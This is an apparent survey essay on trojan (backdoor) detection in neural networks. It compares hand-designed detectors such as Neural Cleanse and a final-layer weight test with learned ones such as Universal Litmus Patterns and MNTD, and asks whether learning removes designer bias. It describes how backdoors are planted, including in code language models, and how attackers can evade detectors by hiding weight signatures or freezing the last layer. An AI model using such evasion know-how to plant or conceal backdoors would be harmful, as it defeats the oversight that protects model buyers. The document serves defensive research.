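# Learned and hand-designed detectors for trojaned models: does learning the detector remove designer bias?

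## What a trojan detector computes, and where its designer's assumptions enter

A trojaned model, or backdoored model, is a machine-learning model with a hidden behaviour that someone added on purpose. It works about as well as a clean model on ordinary inputs, but when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives the output that the attacker chose. A trojan detector is a program that takes a finished model and returns a score for how likely the model is to be trojaned. Some detectors apply a rule that a person wrote from an idea of what trojans look like. For others, called learned detectors, the designer collects examples of clean and trojaned models and fits the rule to them. Supporters of learned detectors claim that fitting the rule frees detection from the designer's preconceptions. Judging that claim requires knowing which parts of a detector a person chooses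 and which parts are learned from data.

### How a trojan gets into a model

The standard example is a stop sign with a sticker on it. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with 8,612 images of U.S. traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. They copied some of the training images, pasted a small yellow square onto the sign in each copy, and changed the label of the altered stop signs to "speed limit". Then they trained an ordinary sign detector on both the original and altered images. The network learned the sticker rule as it learned everything else, by reducing its errors on the labels it received.

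The resulting model averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, compared with 90.0% for a normally trained one, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The team also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A buyer's usual acceptance test would not catch this. The buyer runs the model on labelled images that the trainer never had, and accepts it if the accuracy reaches an agreed level. Those images contain no yellow squares, so the hidden rule is never triggered. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs did fall from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a small rise in accuracy on warning signs hid most of the drop in the average. A buyer without a clean version of the model for comparison would have no reason to find these results suspicious.

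Poisoning the training data is the most common way to insert a trojan. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) list two others in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*: an attacker with access to the finished model can edit its weights directly, or can build the hidden behaviour into the network's architecture. Their work is the final report of TrojAI, a trojan-detection programme that the U.S. intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. TrojAI excluded architectural trojans because a buyer can find them fairly easily by comparing the network's structure with the published design.

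The programme concentrated on inspecting models after training because the finished model is often all that an organisation has to examine. Many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories, or adapt a model that somebody else trained, and can see little or none of the original training data. Adapting a model does not reliably remove a trojan. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a trojaned U.S. sign model on clean Swedish signs, the new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

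The words "on purpose" in the definition are hard to apply because intent can't be read from a model's weights. A model that consistently misclassifies one kind of input may be trojaned or may just be badly trained, and Reese and colleagues describe false positives of this sort as a major problem throughout TrojAI. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker alters after training so that a clean model gets them wrong, and a small patch that does this to many images behaves very much like a trigger. TrojAI researchers also found what they call natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from its data without any attacker, such as associating cows with grass.

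### Scoring a model and grading the scores

A neural network is too large and too irregular an object to judge directly, so a detector first reduces it to a list of numbers, its features. These might be the model's outputs on ten chosen images, or some statistics of its weights. A second function, h, turns the features into a score:

score = h(features(model))

*ARCGEN* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same split, describing its detector as a feature extractor followed by a classifier. The split is useful because a person can set either part by hand or fit it with an optimiser.

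Evaluating a detector requires a measure and a set of models known to be clean or trojaned. The most important measure in this literature is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly picked trojaned model scores higher than a randomly picked clean one. Suppose three clean models score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, and three trojaned models score 0.35, 0.6 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one. The trojaned models at 0.6 and 0.9 score higher than all three clean models, and the one at 0.35 scores higher than two of them. The trojaned model therefore scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

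The other common measure is cross-entropy, which treats the score p as the probability that a model is trojaned. The penalty is −ln p for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. Cross-entropy is the average penalty across models, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 gets a penalty of −ln 0.5, or 0.69, on every model, so a useful detector has to average less than 0.69. The six scores above give a cross-entropy of 0.44.

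A detector can have a good AUC and a bad cross-entropy. Suppose the same six models stay in the same order but all score close to 1, with 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 for the clean models and 0.93, 0.96 and 0.98 for the trojaned ones. The AUC is still 0.89, because it depends only on order, but the cross-entropy is now about 1.30, nearly twice what answering 0.5 every time would give. Confident mistakes increase cross-entropy the most. A clean model with a score of 0.9 has a loss of 2.3, one with 0.99 has a loss of 4.6, and one with 1.0 has an infinite loss.

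TrojAI began with cross-entropy as its main measure. According to Reese and colleagues, the early detectors' probabilities were often on the correct side of 0.5 but poorly calibrated. Teams spent a good deal of time adjusting their outputs, and they learned to clip extreme scores so that no single error could ruin the average. The programme eventually switched to AUC to measure how well a detector separates trojaned from clean models, regardless of calibration.

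AUC also doesn't account for the base rate, so a detector with a high AUC on a balanced collection can still raise too many false alarms to be useful in practice. TrojAI's collection held 19,264 models, roughly half of them trojaned. Suppose instead that one model in a thousand is trojaned, and that a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Of every thousand models, it would flag about fifty clean ones and, on average, 0.9 trojaned ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

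Whatever the measure, the models used for grading have to be new to the detector. A detector overfits when it does well on the models its designer fitted it to and worse on new ones. TrojAI released a training set and kept a test set secret on the servers of NIST, the U.S. standards institute. But teams could submit roughly every twelve hours, and a team that keeps adjusting its detector to a secret test set can overfit to that set too. The programme therefore kept a third, holdout set to check for this.

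### Who chooses what

In a fully hand-designed detector, a person fixes both the features and h. Neural Cleanse, the best-known example, searches for a small pattern for each output class that makes the model assign inputs to that class. It flags the model if the pattern for one class is unusually small. The designer decided what to search for and what counts as unusual. The detector requires no labelled collection of trojaned models, although users may still tune the settings.

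A designer can also fix the features and learn h from data. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (Sikka, Sur and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach, and its method makes it easy to see which parts were designed and which were learned.

The counterfactual attribution detector is based on the hypothesis that a trojan concentrates its effect in a few neurons, called ghost neurons, which show up even on clean images. Using a few clean images, the detector estimates how much each neuron in the last layer before the output contributes towards each class on images that the model assigns to some other class. This estimate is the neuron's counterfactual attribution. For each class, the detector ranks the neurons by attribution, switches them on in order, each at twice the highest activation in the layer, and records the model's accuracy after each step. Accuracy should collapse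 after a handful of neurons in a trojaned model and fall more gradually in a clean one.

These steps produce one accuracy curve per class, and the curves are the features. Learning starts with a neural network that pools the curves, so that the number and order of classes make no difference, and produces a score. Sikka and colleagues trained it on labelled clean and trojaned models. The designers therefore chose the layer, the ranking and the doubling, and decided to record accuracy, while training determined which curve shapes are suspicious. The design of the network was also a deliberate choice, and the team writes that it contains "the right inductive biases" for such curves.

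Finally, a designer can use training to set both parts. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) feed a small set of inputs, called queries, to the suspect model and use its outputs as features. They train the queries together with the classifier that judges the outputs, until the pair separates clean example models from trojaned ones. The designer doesn't specify what a trigger looks like or which neurons to inspect.

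But it does need the examples, and so does the ghost-neuron detector. An optimiser fits any learned part of a detector to a set of clean and trojaned models that somebody chose. That person decided which triggers to insert, how to insert them, what the trojans should do, and which network designs to train. Many of the designer's assumptions behind a learned rule are therefore in its training set, where they are harder to see than in a hand-written rule.

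### What designer bias is

Designer bias here means systematic errors that come from the designer's assumptions about how trojans look. Every detector makes mistakes, but a biased one makes them predictably, on trojans that break those assumptions.

*BadNets* shows how a designer's assumption could limit a detector, although Gu and colleagues were not building one. In a trojaned classifier of handwritten digits, they found first-layer filters that served only to recognise the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign models, where the trigger showed up instead in a few groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer. A designer who had studied only the digit classifier might have built a detector that looks for dedicated first-layer filters. That detector would have caught the digit trojans but consistently missed the traffic-sign ones, because those models have no such filters.

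The best-documented version of the ghost-neuron detector had an AUC of 0.95 on digit models and 0.89 on the first round of TrojAI image models, but 0.75 and 0.72 on the second and third rounds, which were more varied. Sikka and colleagues broke down the second-round results of a close variant by type of trojan. Its AUC was 0.83 for coloured-polygon triggers and 0.65 for photographic filters applied to the whole image. It was 0.95 for triggers that worked on images of every class, but 0.55, barely better than chance, for those that worked on images of only one class.

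The team's explanation is that these trojans are harder to localise in a few neurons, or leave a fainter shortcut in the network. That seems right, and it means the errors occur where the detector's founding hypothesis is weakest. Trojans that affect only one class are not unusual. One example is the sticker that makes a model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

### The case for learning, and the objection to it

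People who build learned detectors have a valid objection to hand-written rules. Xu and colleagues point out that Neural Cleanse assumes a shortcut from all other classes to a single target class. An attacker can violate that assumption by choosing a different goal, such as a trigger that makes a digit classifier answer 1 for 0, 2 for 1, and so on, with 0 for 9. This "all-to-all" attack has no single target class. Xu and colleagues say their own method makes no assumption about the attacker's strategy. Yang and colleagues claim more generally that learning to extract the features "avoids human biases".

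A hand-written rule can only use regularities that somebody noticed, whereas an optimiser may find others. Learned detectors are also easier to update. When a new attack appears, their owner can add examples and refit instead of having to think of a better rule. TrojAI required official submissions to support retraining on a new population of models.

Taken literally, though, the claim conflicts with an old result about learning in general. Suppose a detector's features are three yes-or-no facts about a model, which gives eight possible combinations, and the labelled examples cover five of them. A complete rule must label all eight combinations "trojaned" or "clean". The examples settle five of those labels and leave three open, so 2³ = 8 different rules fit the examples perfectly. If a suspect model has one of the three uncovered combinations, four of these rules classify it as trojaned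 and four as clean. A learner with no preference among rules that fit equally well can only guess at random.

More examples help only if they include the new model's exact combination of feature values. Real features are mostly continuous, so a new model almost never matches an old one exactly. To classify it, a learner has to prefer some rules to others for reasons that don't come from the examples. Machine learning researchers call such a preference a bias, without implying a fault. Gordon and desJardins, who wrote on how to evaluate and select biases, quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict agreement with the examples. They distinguish representational bias, which limits the rules a learner can express, from procedural bias, which affects the order in which it searches through them. In a trojan detector,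 the choice of features is a representational bias, and the choice of training algorithm is mostly a procedural one.

A defender of learned detectors can reasonably reply that a preference for smooth or simple rules is a bias in Mitchell's sense but not an opinion about trojans. If the designer put in nothing else, "avoids human biases" would be a forgivable exaggeration.

The designer's assumptions also enter a learned detector through its training examples. Real trojaned models can't be collected the way real spam can be for a spam filter. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild, and they identified no coordinated attack when they ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories. So practically every trojaned model in a training set was made by researchers, using a recipe they chose. Xu and colleagues drew theirs from a broad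 distribution of attack settings, which they wrote themselves. They also tried training on clean models only and flagging whatever looked different. That sometimes worked well, but in other cases they could not train a proper classifier that way.

I think logic alone shows that a learned detector can't avoid designer bias, if "avoid" means that no human assumption remains. A much more interesting question is still open, which is whether a learned detector makes fewer errors than a hand-designed one on trojans that neither designer had in mind. Only tests on unfamiliar models can answer that.

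### Ways a suspect model can be unfamiliar

Distribution shift occurs when the models a detector is applied to differ in kind from those it was fitted to. Five such shifts come up repeatedly for trojan detectors.

- **Trigger.** The pattern may differ in shape, size, position or kind. A polygon occupies one spot in an image, and a filter changes all of it.
- **Attack method.** Xu and colleagues consider four: pasting a pattern into training inputs, blending a pattern into them, altering a finished model without its training data, and a "latent" attack in which the trojan does nothing until the victim adapts the model to a new task.
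- **Malicious goal.** The trigger may send every input to one class, send each class to a different one, or affect only a few classes and leave the rest alone.
- **Architecture.** The suspect model may use a network design that was absent from the training set. Yang and colleagues report that earlier learned detectors got much worse on such models, which is an awkward finding for a paper that credits learning with avoiding human biases.
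- **Task.** A detector for image classifiers may have to judge a language model. Reese and colleagues found that techniques which worked in one domain often failed in another, and that moving them took the teams significant work.

A real suspect model can differ in several of these ways at once, and also in how it was trained. Models fine-tuned from the same public source keep similar weights, which makes an odd change easier to spot, whereas models trained from scratch vary much more. TrojAI trained its models from scratch where it could, partly to make detection harder.

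Many published figures involve a smaller shift between training and test models than they appear to. Sikka and colleagues split each collection at random, with 80% of the models for training and 10% for testing, so the test models came from the same mix of triggers, goals and architectures as the training models. Their detector's AUC of 0.75 on TrojAI's second round comes from this kind of split.

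## Hand-designed rules: Neural Cleanse and the final-layer weight test

A detector with a fixed rule isn't trained on a collection of models, so nobody can inflate its results by testing it on models like the ones it was trained on, and any failure is the fault of the rule. Neural Cleanse and the final-layer weight test are good cases to study because each starts from a simple assumption. Neural Cleanse assumes that a trojan makes inputs unusually easy to push into one class, while the final-layer test assumes that it makes one class's weights unusually large.

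### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) detects trojaned models by how little of each image must change to make the model give the same answer for all of them. Making a clean traffic-sign model read every sign as a speed limit would require repainting a large part of each picture, whereas a sticker is enough in a trojaned model. The defender needs the suspect model, some correctly labelled clean images, and hardware to run a search.

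The detector takes each class t in turn and searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m. The pattern is a full-sized image. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x at that point:

altered image = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

An optimiser then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(t, f(altered image)) + λ · |m|

Here f is the model, ℓ is the cross-entropy penalty for any answer other than t, and |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ balances the two aims, and the program adjusts it during the search so that the final pattern sends more than 99% of the clean images to class t. Researchers call this kind of search trigger inversion, and teams in TrojAI used it too.

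The search gives one mask size per class, and the detector then looks for a class whose mask is much smaller than the rest. It measures spread by the median absolute deviation, or MAD: take each size's distance from the median, then take the median of those distances. Each class gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

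Suppose a ten-class model has mask sizes of 95, 100, 102, 98, 105, 97, 110, 101, 99 and 20. The median is 99.5 and the MAD is 2.5, so the last class has an index of 79.5 / (1.4826 × 2.5) = 21.4. The class with a mask of 110 also exceeds the threshold, with an index of 2.8, but the detector doesn't flag it because a large mask means the class is hard to reach, and a trigger can only make its target easier to reach.

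Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned models and their clean counterparts. Four trojans used a white square covering about 1% of the image as the trigger, in models that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The other two used triggers designed to excite particular neurons. All six trojaned models had an index above 3, and all six clean ones were below 2.

The detector was less precise about which class the attacker had chosen. It always flagged the right one, but in a model that recognised 1,283 people it also flagged 23 classes the attacker had not targeted. This may be partly because the threshold doesn't adjust for the number of classes. If 1,283 clean mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 29 would fall more than two standard deviations below the median by chance.

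The recovered pattern doesn't have to match the attacker's. In one of the neuron-based trojans, the original trigger covered 3,481 pixels, but the search found a working substitute of about 311 pixels in a different part of the image. The search is slow, taking 14.6 seconds per class on the 1,283-person model, or 5.2 hours in all. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by abandoning unpromising classes early.

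### Where Neural Cleanse should fail

The rule needs a small trigger that works on images of every class, and a target class that stands out from the others. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when each of these conditions fails.

Neural Cleanse tested larger white-square triggers on 32 × 32 traffic-sign images. When the square exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image, the target class's mask was no longer unusually small and the detector missed the trojan. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the 1,283-person face model. This limit depends on the size of the clean classes' masks, which a defender can measure but not choose.

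An attacker can also hide a target class by adding triggers for several others. Suppose five classes in the ten-class example each have their own trigger, with masks of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22, and the other five have masks of 95, 98, 100, 102 and 105. The median is now 58.5, the MAD is 39.5, and the smallest mask has an index of only 0.7. In the team's traffic-sign tests, detection became very difficult once more than eight of the 43 classes were targets. The searches still recovered a correct trigger for every target, so only the comparison of mask sizes failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the recovered patterns by eye.

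To find a trigger that works on only one class of image, like the stop-sign sticker, the detector has to search for a pattern for each pair of source and target classes, which multiplies the work by the number of classes. The team tried this successfully on a digit model with one such trojan but left a detailed evaluation for later.

The comparison also fails when there are too few classes. Neural Cleanse can never flag a model with only two. The median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both are equally far from it, and the MAD equals that distance. Both classes therefore have an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, even if one mask is a single pixel and the other covers the whole image.

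Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, proposed a rule that judges each class separately. For each clean image of a class, their detector finds the smallest change that makes the model misclassify it, then measures the share of the class's other images that the same change flips. The average of these shares is the class's expected transferability. In a trojaned model, the smallest change is often close to the trigger, which works on almost every image. In a clean model, it usually works only on the image it was made for.

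Their threshold is always one half, and they derive it by considering two random images from the class. Either each image's change flips the other image, or neither does, or only one does. If P_both and P_neither are the probabilities of the first two outcomes, then

expected transferability = 1/2 + 1/2 × (P_both − P_neither)

A class therefore exceeds one half exactly when mutual transfer is more common than no transfer. The formula is a theorem, but the claim that clean models fall below one half is empirical. Xiang and colleagues support it with earlier work on adversarial examples and their own experiments. They removed the need for many classes by adding an assumption about how clean classifiers behave, which anyone can test on a clean model.

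### The final-layer weight test

Trigger inversion needs images and a lot of computing. In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) proposed a test that needs neither. It uses only the weights in the network's last layer, where each class has its own row. The model scores a class by multiplying that row's weights by the features from the earlier layers and adding the results.

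The hypothesis comes from how training changes these rows. For an image with features z, one training step changes the row W_i of class i roughly as follows:

W_i ← W_i + η (y_i − ŷ_i) z

Here η is the step size, y_i is 1 if the image's label is i and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_i is the probability the model assigns to class i. The bracket is positive only for images labelled i, so training adds multiples of the features of a clean class's own images to its row and subtracts multiples of other images' features. But an attacker takes images from every class, adds the trigger and labels them all with the target class. Those images keep most of their original features, so training adds multiples of every class's features to the target's row. In many networks the features can't be negative, because the previous layer sets negative values to zero. The target's average weight should then be higher than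 any other class's.

To check for this, the test uses Dixon's Q, a statistic for finding a single outlier in a small sample:

Q = (largest average − second largest) / (largest average − smallest)

If eight classes have average weights of −0.010, −0.008, −0.007, −0.006, −0.005, −0.004, −0.002 and 0.010, then Q = 0.012 / 0.020 = 0.6. The standard cut-off for eight values is 0.468 at 90% confidence, so the test would flag this model and identify the last class as the target.

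Fields and colleagues evaluated the test on over 700 models and reported 100% detection on datasets that trojan researchers commonly use. That figure rests mainly on 40 trojaned and 20 clean traffic-sign models, which Q separated perfectly. In a smaller group of neuron-based trojans, the test missed an age classifier. The attack had raised the target's average weight there too, but from an unusually low starting value, which a defender who sees only the finished model can't know.

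The results on 676 TrojAI models depended on the trigger. With a cut-off of 0.38, the test missed 2% of models with coloured-polygon triggers and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. For photographic filters at a false-positive rate of 9%, the paper's text says the test missed 2% of models, but its table of error rates says 16.3%. With false positives held to 4%, the test missed 19.7% of the filter models. Fewer of an image's original features survive a filter, so the argument about the target's row is weaker.

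### What breaks the final-layer hypothesis

Two May 2026 papers by overlapping teams re-evaluated the weight test while introducing their own detectors: *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) and *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026). We can use their results to check the hypothesis one condition at a time.

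The test's accuracy depends heavily on the model's architecture. Using patch triggers of various shapes and colours, Yu and colleagues found that it caught 71 of 72 trojaned ResNet18 models but none of 72 trojaned PreactResNet18 models, which apply much the same operations in a different order. One likely reason is that PreactResNet18's final features can be negative, so adding them to a row of weights needn't raise the row's average. That can't be the whole explanation, because the test also did badly on VGG16, whose features are non-negative. VGG16 ends in several fully connected layers, and the trojan's effect may be spread across them.

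Some attacks keep the evidence out of the last layer. In one family, the attacker poisons only the part of the network that computes features, and the victim then trains a new classifier on top of it. The new classifier never trains on the mislabelled images that would have enlarged the target's row. The test caught 3 of 120 such models in experiments by Yu, Yin and colleagues. It also caught only 6 of 44 models trojaned by LOTUS, an attack that divides the images into groups and gives each group its own trigger.

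The signature also seems to be absent from language models that classify program code. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, examined trojaned versions of nine pretrained models. Some judged whether code was safe or vulnerable, and others whether two pieces of code were equivalent. The triggers were lines of code with no effect or renamed variables. The team plotted the final-layer weights of the two classes and found no shift between them. (Dixon's Q would have been no help, because with only two values it always equals 1.)

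Hussain and colleagues suggest that the trojan's effect is spread thinly over a much larger network, and that code triggers leave a weaker signature than image filters. The first suggestion fits poorly with their second experiment, in which they froze the pretrained weights and trained only the classifier layer, so the trojan could only be in that layer. Four of the models had triggers that worked more than 60% of the time, but the weights still showed no major shift. Negative features could be part of the reason here too, since language models commonly produce them.

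### Two lightweight detectors from 2026

The new detectors in the two 2026 papers are DFBScanner and HTell. Their designers fitted parts of both to labelled models, so neither is purely a fixed rule, although both look simple enough to be one.

DFBScanner, by Yu, Fang and colleagues, extends the final-layer test. Its designers wrote 62 indicators of an odd-looking class, including the average weight, the length of the weight vector and the bias (a constant the layer adds to the class's score). The detector averages the indicators into one value per class, compares the resulting profile with the average profile of clean models, and flags the model if the two are too dissimilar. The designers used 160 clean and 864 trojaned models to select indicators and set the threshold. In the best-performing version, they did this separately for each combination of architecture and dataset. The features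 are therefore hand-designed, and the decision rule is partly learned.

The table gives results from Yu and colleagues on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean models. Each cell shows the percentage of trojaned models caught, then the percentage of clean models wrongly flagged.

| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Final-layer test | DFBScanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10 digits) | 100 / 0 | 15 / 45.5 | 100 / 0 |
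| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 52.8 / 18.2 | 56.7 / 7.6 | 88.3 / 1.5 |
| GTSRB (43 traffic signs) | 54.2 / 12.8 | 75.7 / 9.0 | 99.0 / 0 |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 69.6 / 15.9 | 42.5 / 4.5 | 97.9 / 2.3 |

Neural Cleanse did well against simple patches and badly against subtler triggers, as its assumption would suggest. Its figures need some caution because, to save time on the two larger datasets, the team searched for a trigger only for the suspected target class, which changes the comparison the method relies on. The paper also gives an overall detection rate of 45%, but its figures for the individual datasets work out to 58%.

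DFBScanner's headline result, a 97.17% detection rate with a 0.95% false-positive rate, comes from this smaller collection. On the full set of 4,320 trojaned and 382 clean models, it detected 97.22% of the trojaned models, but its false-positive rate rose to 4.19%.

Most of its success seems to come from the hand-written indicators. Using all 62 without selecting among them, it still caught 95.9% of the smaller collection with 4.2% false positives. The team also configured it with a random half of the attacks and tested it on all of them. Detection fell by no more than about two percentage points on any dataset. This is encouraging evidence that it can detect unfamiliar attacks, although the architectures and datasets stayed the same.

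HTell, by Yu, Yin and colleagues, uses a simpler measurement. It feeds random numbers directly into the network's final block and records the average probability of each class. A clean ten-class model should give each class about 0.1. If one class gets 0.6, the detector flags the model and reports that class. The designers used 85 clean and 485 trojaned models to choose the kind of random numbers, the exact statistic and the threshold for each architecture. Using the wrong kind of random numbers reduced detection on EfficientNet models from 96.8% to 62.5%.

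HTell caught 99.03% of 4,850 trojaned models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model. But its basic rule, like that of Neural Cleanse, looks for one class that stands out, so it is poorly suited to all-to-all attacks. For those, Yu and colleagues compared a model's whole response profile with that of clean models, using another 70 clean and trojaned models to configure the comparison. This version caught 693 of 700 models with all-to-all trojans. Both sets of results come from the detectors' own designers, who tested mostly on architectures and datasets they had also used for calibration.

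### The advantages of a fixed rule

A fixed rule's clearest practical advantage is that it needs no models to train on. Configuring DFBScanner took 1,024 models and configuring HTell took 570, and HTell's designers say calibrating it for a new architecture can still be difficult. A buyer with one unusual model may be unable to produce such a collection.

This advantage is limited in practice because a rule with a fixed form can still need tuning. Both 2026 teams retuned the older detectors' thresholds for each combination of architecture and dataset, and Yu, Fang and colleagues explain that the published values were no longer the best. Xiang and colleagues' threshold of one half is a serious attempt to avoid such tuning, since it comes from an argument about classifiers in general.

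The other advantage is that anyone can read the assumption and work out its consequences. A few lines of algebra show, without an experiment, that Neural Cleanse can't flag a two-class model. Wang and colleagues could list their detector's likely failures and test them in the same paper. When a rule fails, its assumption also suggests where to look for the cause, as with the negative features in PreactResNet18.

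Fields and colleagues showed that an attacker who knows this assumption can hide the weight signature by adding a training penalty that keeps the target's average weight close to the others. The penalty lowered accuracy on clean images from 97.6% to 95.8% and left an unnatural cluster of weights that a defender could learn to look for.

A simpler attack is to train a clean model, freeze its last layer, and retrain the rest on poisoned data, so that the last layer is identical to a clean model's. DFBScanner caught 11.7% of such models on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs, and HTell caught 10.7% and 5.0%. In the DFBScanner tests, the attack lowered clean accuracy by more than two percentage points and made the triggers noticeably less reliable, but in the HTell tests, accuracy fell by less than one point and the triggers worked slightly better than before. HTell's detection rate recovered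 to about 90% when its designers fed the random numbers in one block earlier, but an attacker who expects this could try freezing that block too.

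## Learning which inputs to test: Universal Litmus Patterns and MNTD

An attacker can defeat a test of a model's last-layer weights by leaving that layer clean, but the model must still give the attacker's answer when the trigger appears. A detector can therefore examine the model's outputs instead. Choosing which inputs to test is hard because a trojaned model behaves like a clean model on almost every input, and the defender doesn't know the trigger.

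In 2019, two teams proposed learning the test inputs from examples of clean and trojaned models. Their detectors, Universal Litmus Patterns and Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), had AUCs close to 1 in many of their designers' tests. Other researchers later got much worse results, so the original figures are best read as a record of how the detectors performed under conditions their designers chose.

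### Universal Litmus Patterns

In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) trained a few images that a defender can feed to any suspect model for a given task. The patterns are named after litmus paper, which gives a quick reading on a liquid without a full analysis.

Training starts from a collection of models f₁ to f_N with labels c₁ to c_N, where a label says whether the model is clean or trojaned. The detector feeds M images, z₁ to z_M, to each model and records the logits, which are the raw class scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. With ten images and ten classes, this gives 100 numbers per model. A one-layer classifier h turns those numbers into a probability that the model is trojaned. An optimiser then looks for the images and the classifier that together minimise

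Σ L(h(f_n(z₁), …, f_n(z_M)), c_n) + λ Σ R(z_m)

The first sum runs over the example models, and L is the cross-entropy penalty for a wrong verdict. The second sum runs over the images. R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckled images, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The example models stay fixed, so the optimiser can change only the classifier's weights and the images' pixels. If brightening a pixel would move the trojaned models' outputs further from the clean models' outputs, the optimiser brightens it.

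Kolouri and colleagues also switched off random parts of the example models during training, so that the images wouldn't depend on the details of particular networks. They argue that the method works because each image turns into a collage of many possible triggers. An image-recognition network responds to a feature more or less wherever it appears, so a trojaned model is likely to react to part of the collage.

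The trojans in these experiments made models misclassify images of one class as one other class. The ghost-neuron detector could barely distinguish models with this kind of trojan from clean ones. The team made 20 small patches by hand as triggers, and used ten in the training models and the other ten in the test models. On traffic signs and Tiny-ImageNet, the test trojans also used pairs of source and target classes that did not occur in training. Each experiment used between 1,000 and 2,000 models.

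The next table gives the AUCs. For the random images, the team trained only the classifier and left the pixels as noise.

| Dataset and network type | Ten random images | Simplified Neural Cleanse | One trained image | Ten trained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
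| Traffic signs, ResNet | 0.58 | not run | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet | 0.54 | not run | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Tuning the images clearly matters on every dataset except the digits, where a single random image reached an AUC of 0.94. Adding more random images made the digit results worse, probably because they gave the classifier more irrelevant numbers to overfit. Adding more trained images improved the results. On the ResNet traffic-sign models, one trained image was useless, but five raised the AUC to 0.96.

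Trained images kept their advantage over random images when fewer of the training images were poisoned. In the standard digit models, the ratio of poisoned to clean images was 50%. As Kolouri and colleagues lowered it in stages to 1%, detection accuracy stayed above 95% with five trained images but fell to almost 60% with random images.

For their comparison with Neural Cleanse, Kolouri and colleagues built their own variant, which searches for a patch for every pair of source and target classes and scores the model by the most successful search. They gave it the trigger's size in advance, which should have helped, and dropped the penalty that keeps the mask small. But they also dropped the comparison between classes, which the original uses to decide whether a model is trojaned. The variant's AUC of 0.59 on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how the published detector would have done.

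The speed difference is easier to accept. Searching every pair of classes took about 30 minutes for one traffic-sign model, while feeding in the trained images took about 20 milliseconds, or 90,000 times less. These times exclude training the example models, which the defender does once for each task.

### How new the held-out triggers were

Kolouri and colleagues write that they assume no knowledge of the attacker's triggers or target class. That is accurate for any single test model, since its patch was not used to train the detector. But the same people made all 20 patches, kept them the same size within each dataset, and used them all for the same kind of attack. A detector could do well in this test by learning how models react to small patches in general, even if it could not find other kinds of trojans.

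One experiment varied the patches more, by changing their size between training and testing. The team trained five images on traffic-sign models with 7 × 7 triggers and tested them on models with 5 × 5 triggers, which gave an AUC of 0.83, and the reverse gave 0.80. When the training and test triggers were the same size, five images scored 0.88 on one type of network and 0.96 on the other. The detector got noticeably worse even though a two-pixel difference in width is about the mildest change an attacker could make.

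### MNTD's shadow models

Xu and colleagues designed MNTD for a defender who knows less. Their detector needs only the suspect model's output probabilities, and the defender has clean data equal to 2% of the original training set, compared with 50% for the attacker. The defender must still know the task and, in the main experiments, the architecture.

The defender first trains 2,048 clean shadow models on the small dataset, each from a different random starting point, and 2,048 trojaned ones, each with a different trojan. Another 256 of each are for validation. Shadow models can be inaccurate. On CIFAR-10, the clean ones got 39% of images right, compared with 61% for the attacker's clean models.

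To make a trojaned shadow model, the program draws an attack at random, applies it to some of the training data and trains on the result. Xu and colleagues call this "jumbo learning". Every trigger it can produce follows one formula:

x' = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α)t + αx)

Here x is the original value of a pixel and x' the new one. The mask m is 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, t is the trigger's value at that pixel, and α is its transparency. If a dark pixel with x = 0.2 is inside the mask (m = 1), a white trigger (t = 1) with a transparency of 0.8 lightens it slightly, to (1 − 0.8) × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. With α = 0 the trigger would be opaque and the pixel would turn white, and with m = 0 the pixel would stay at 0.2.

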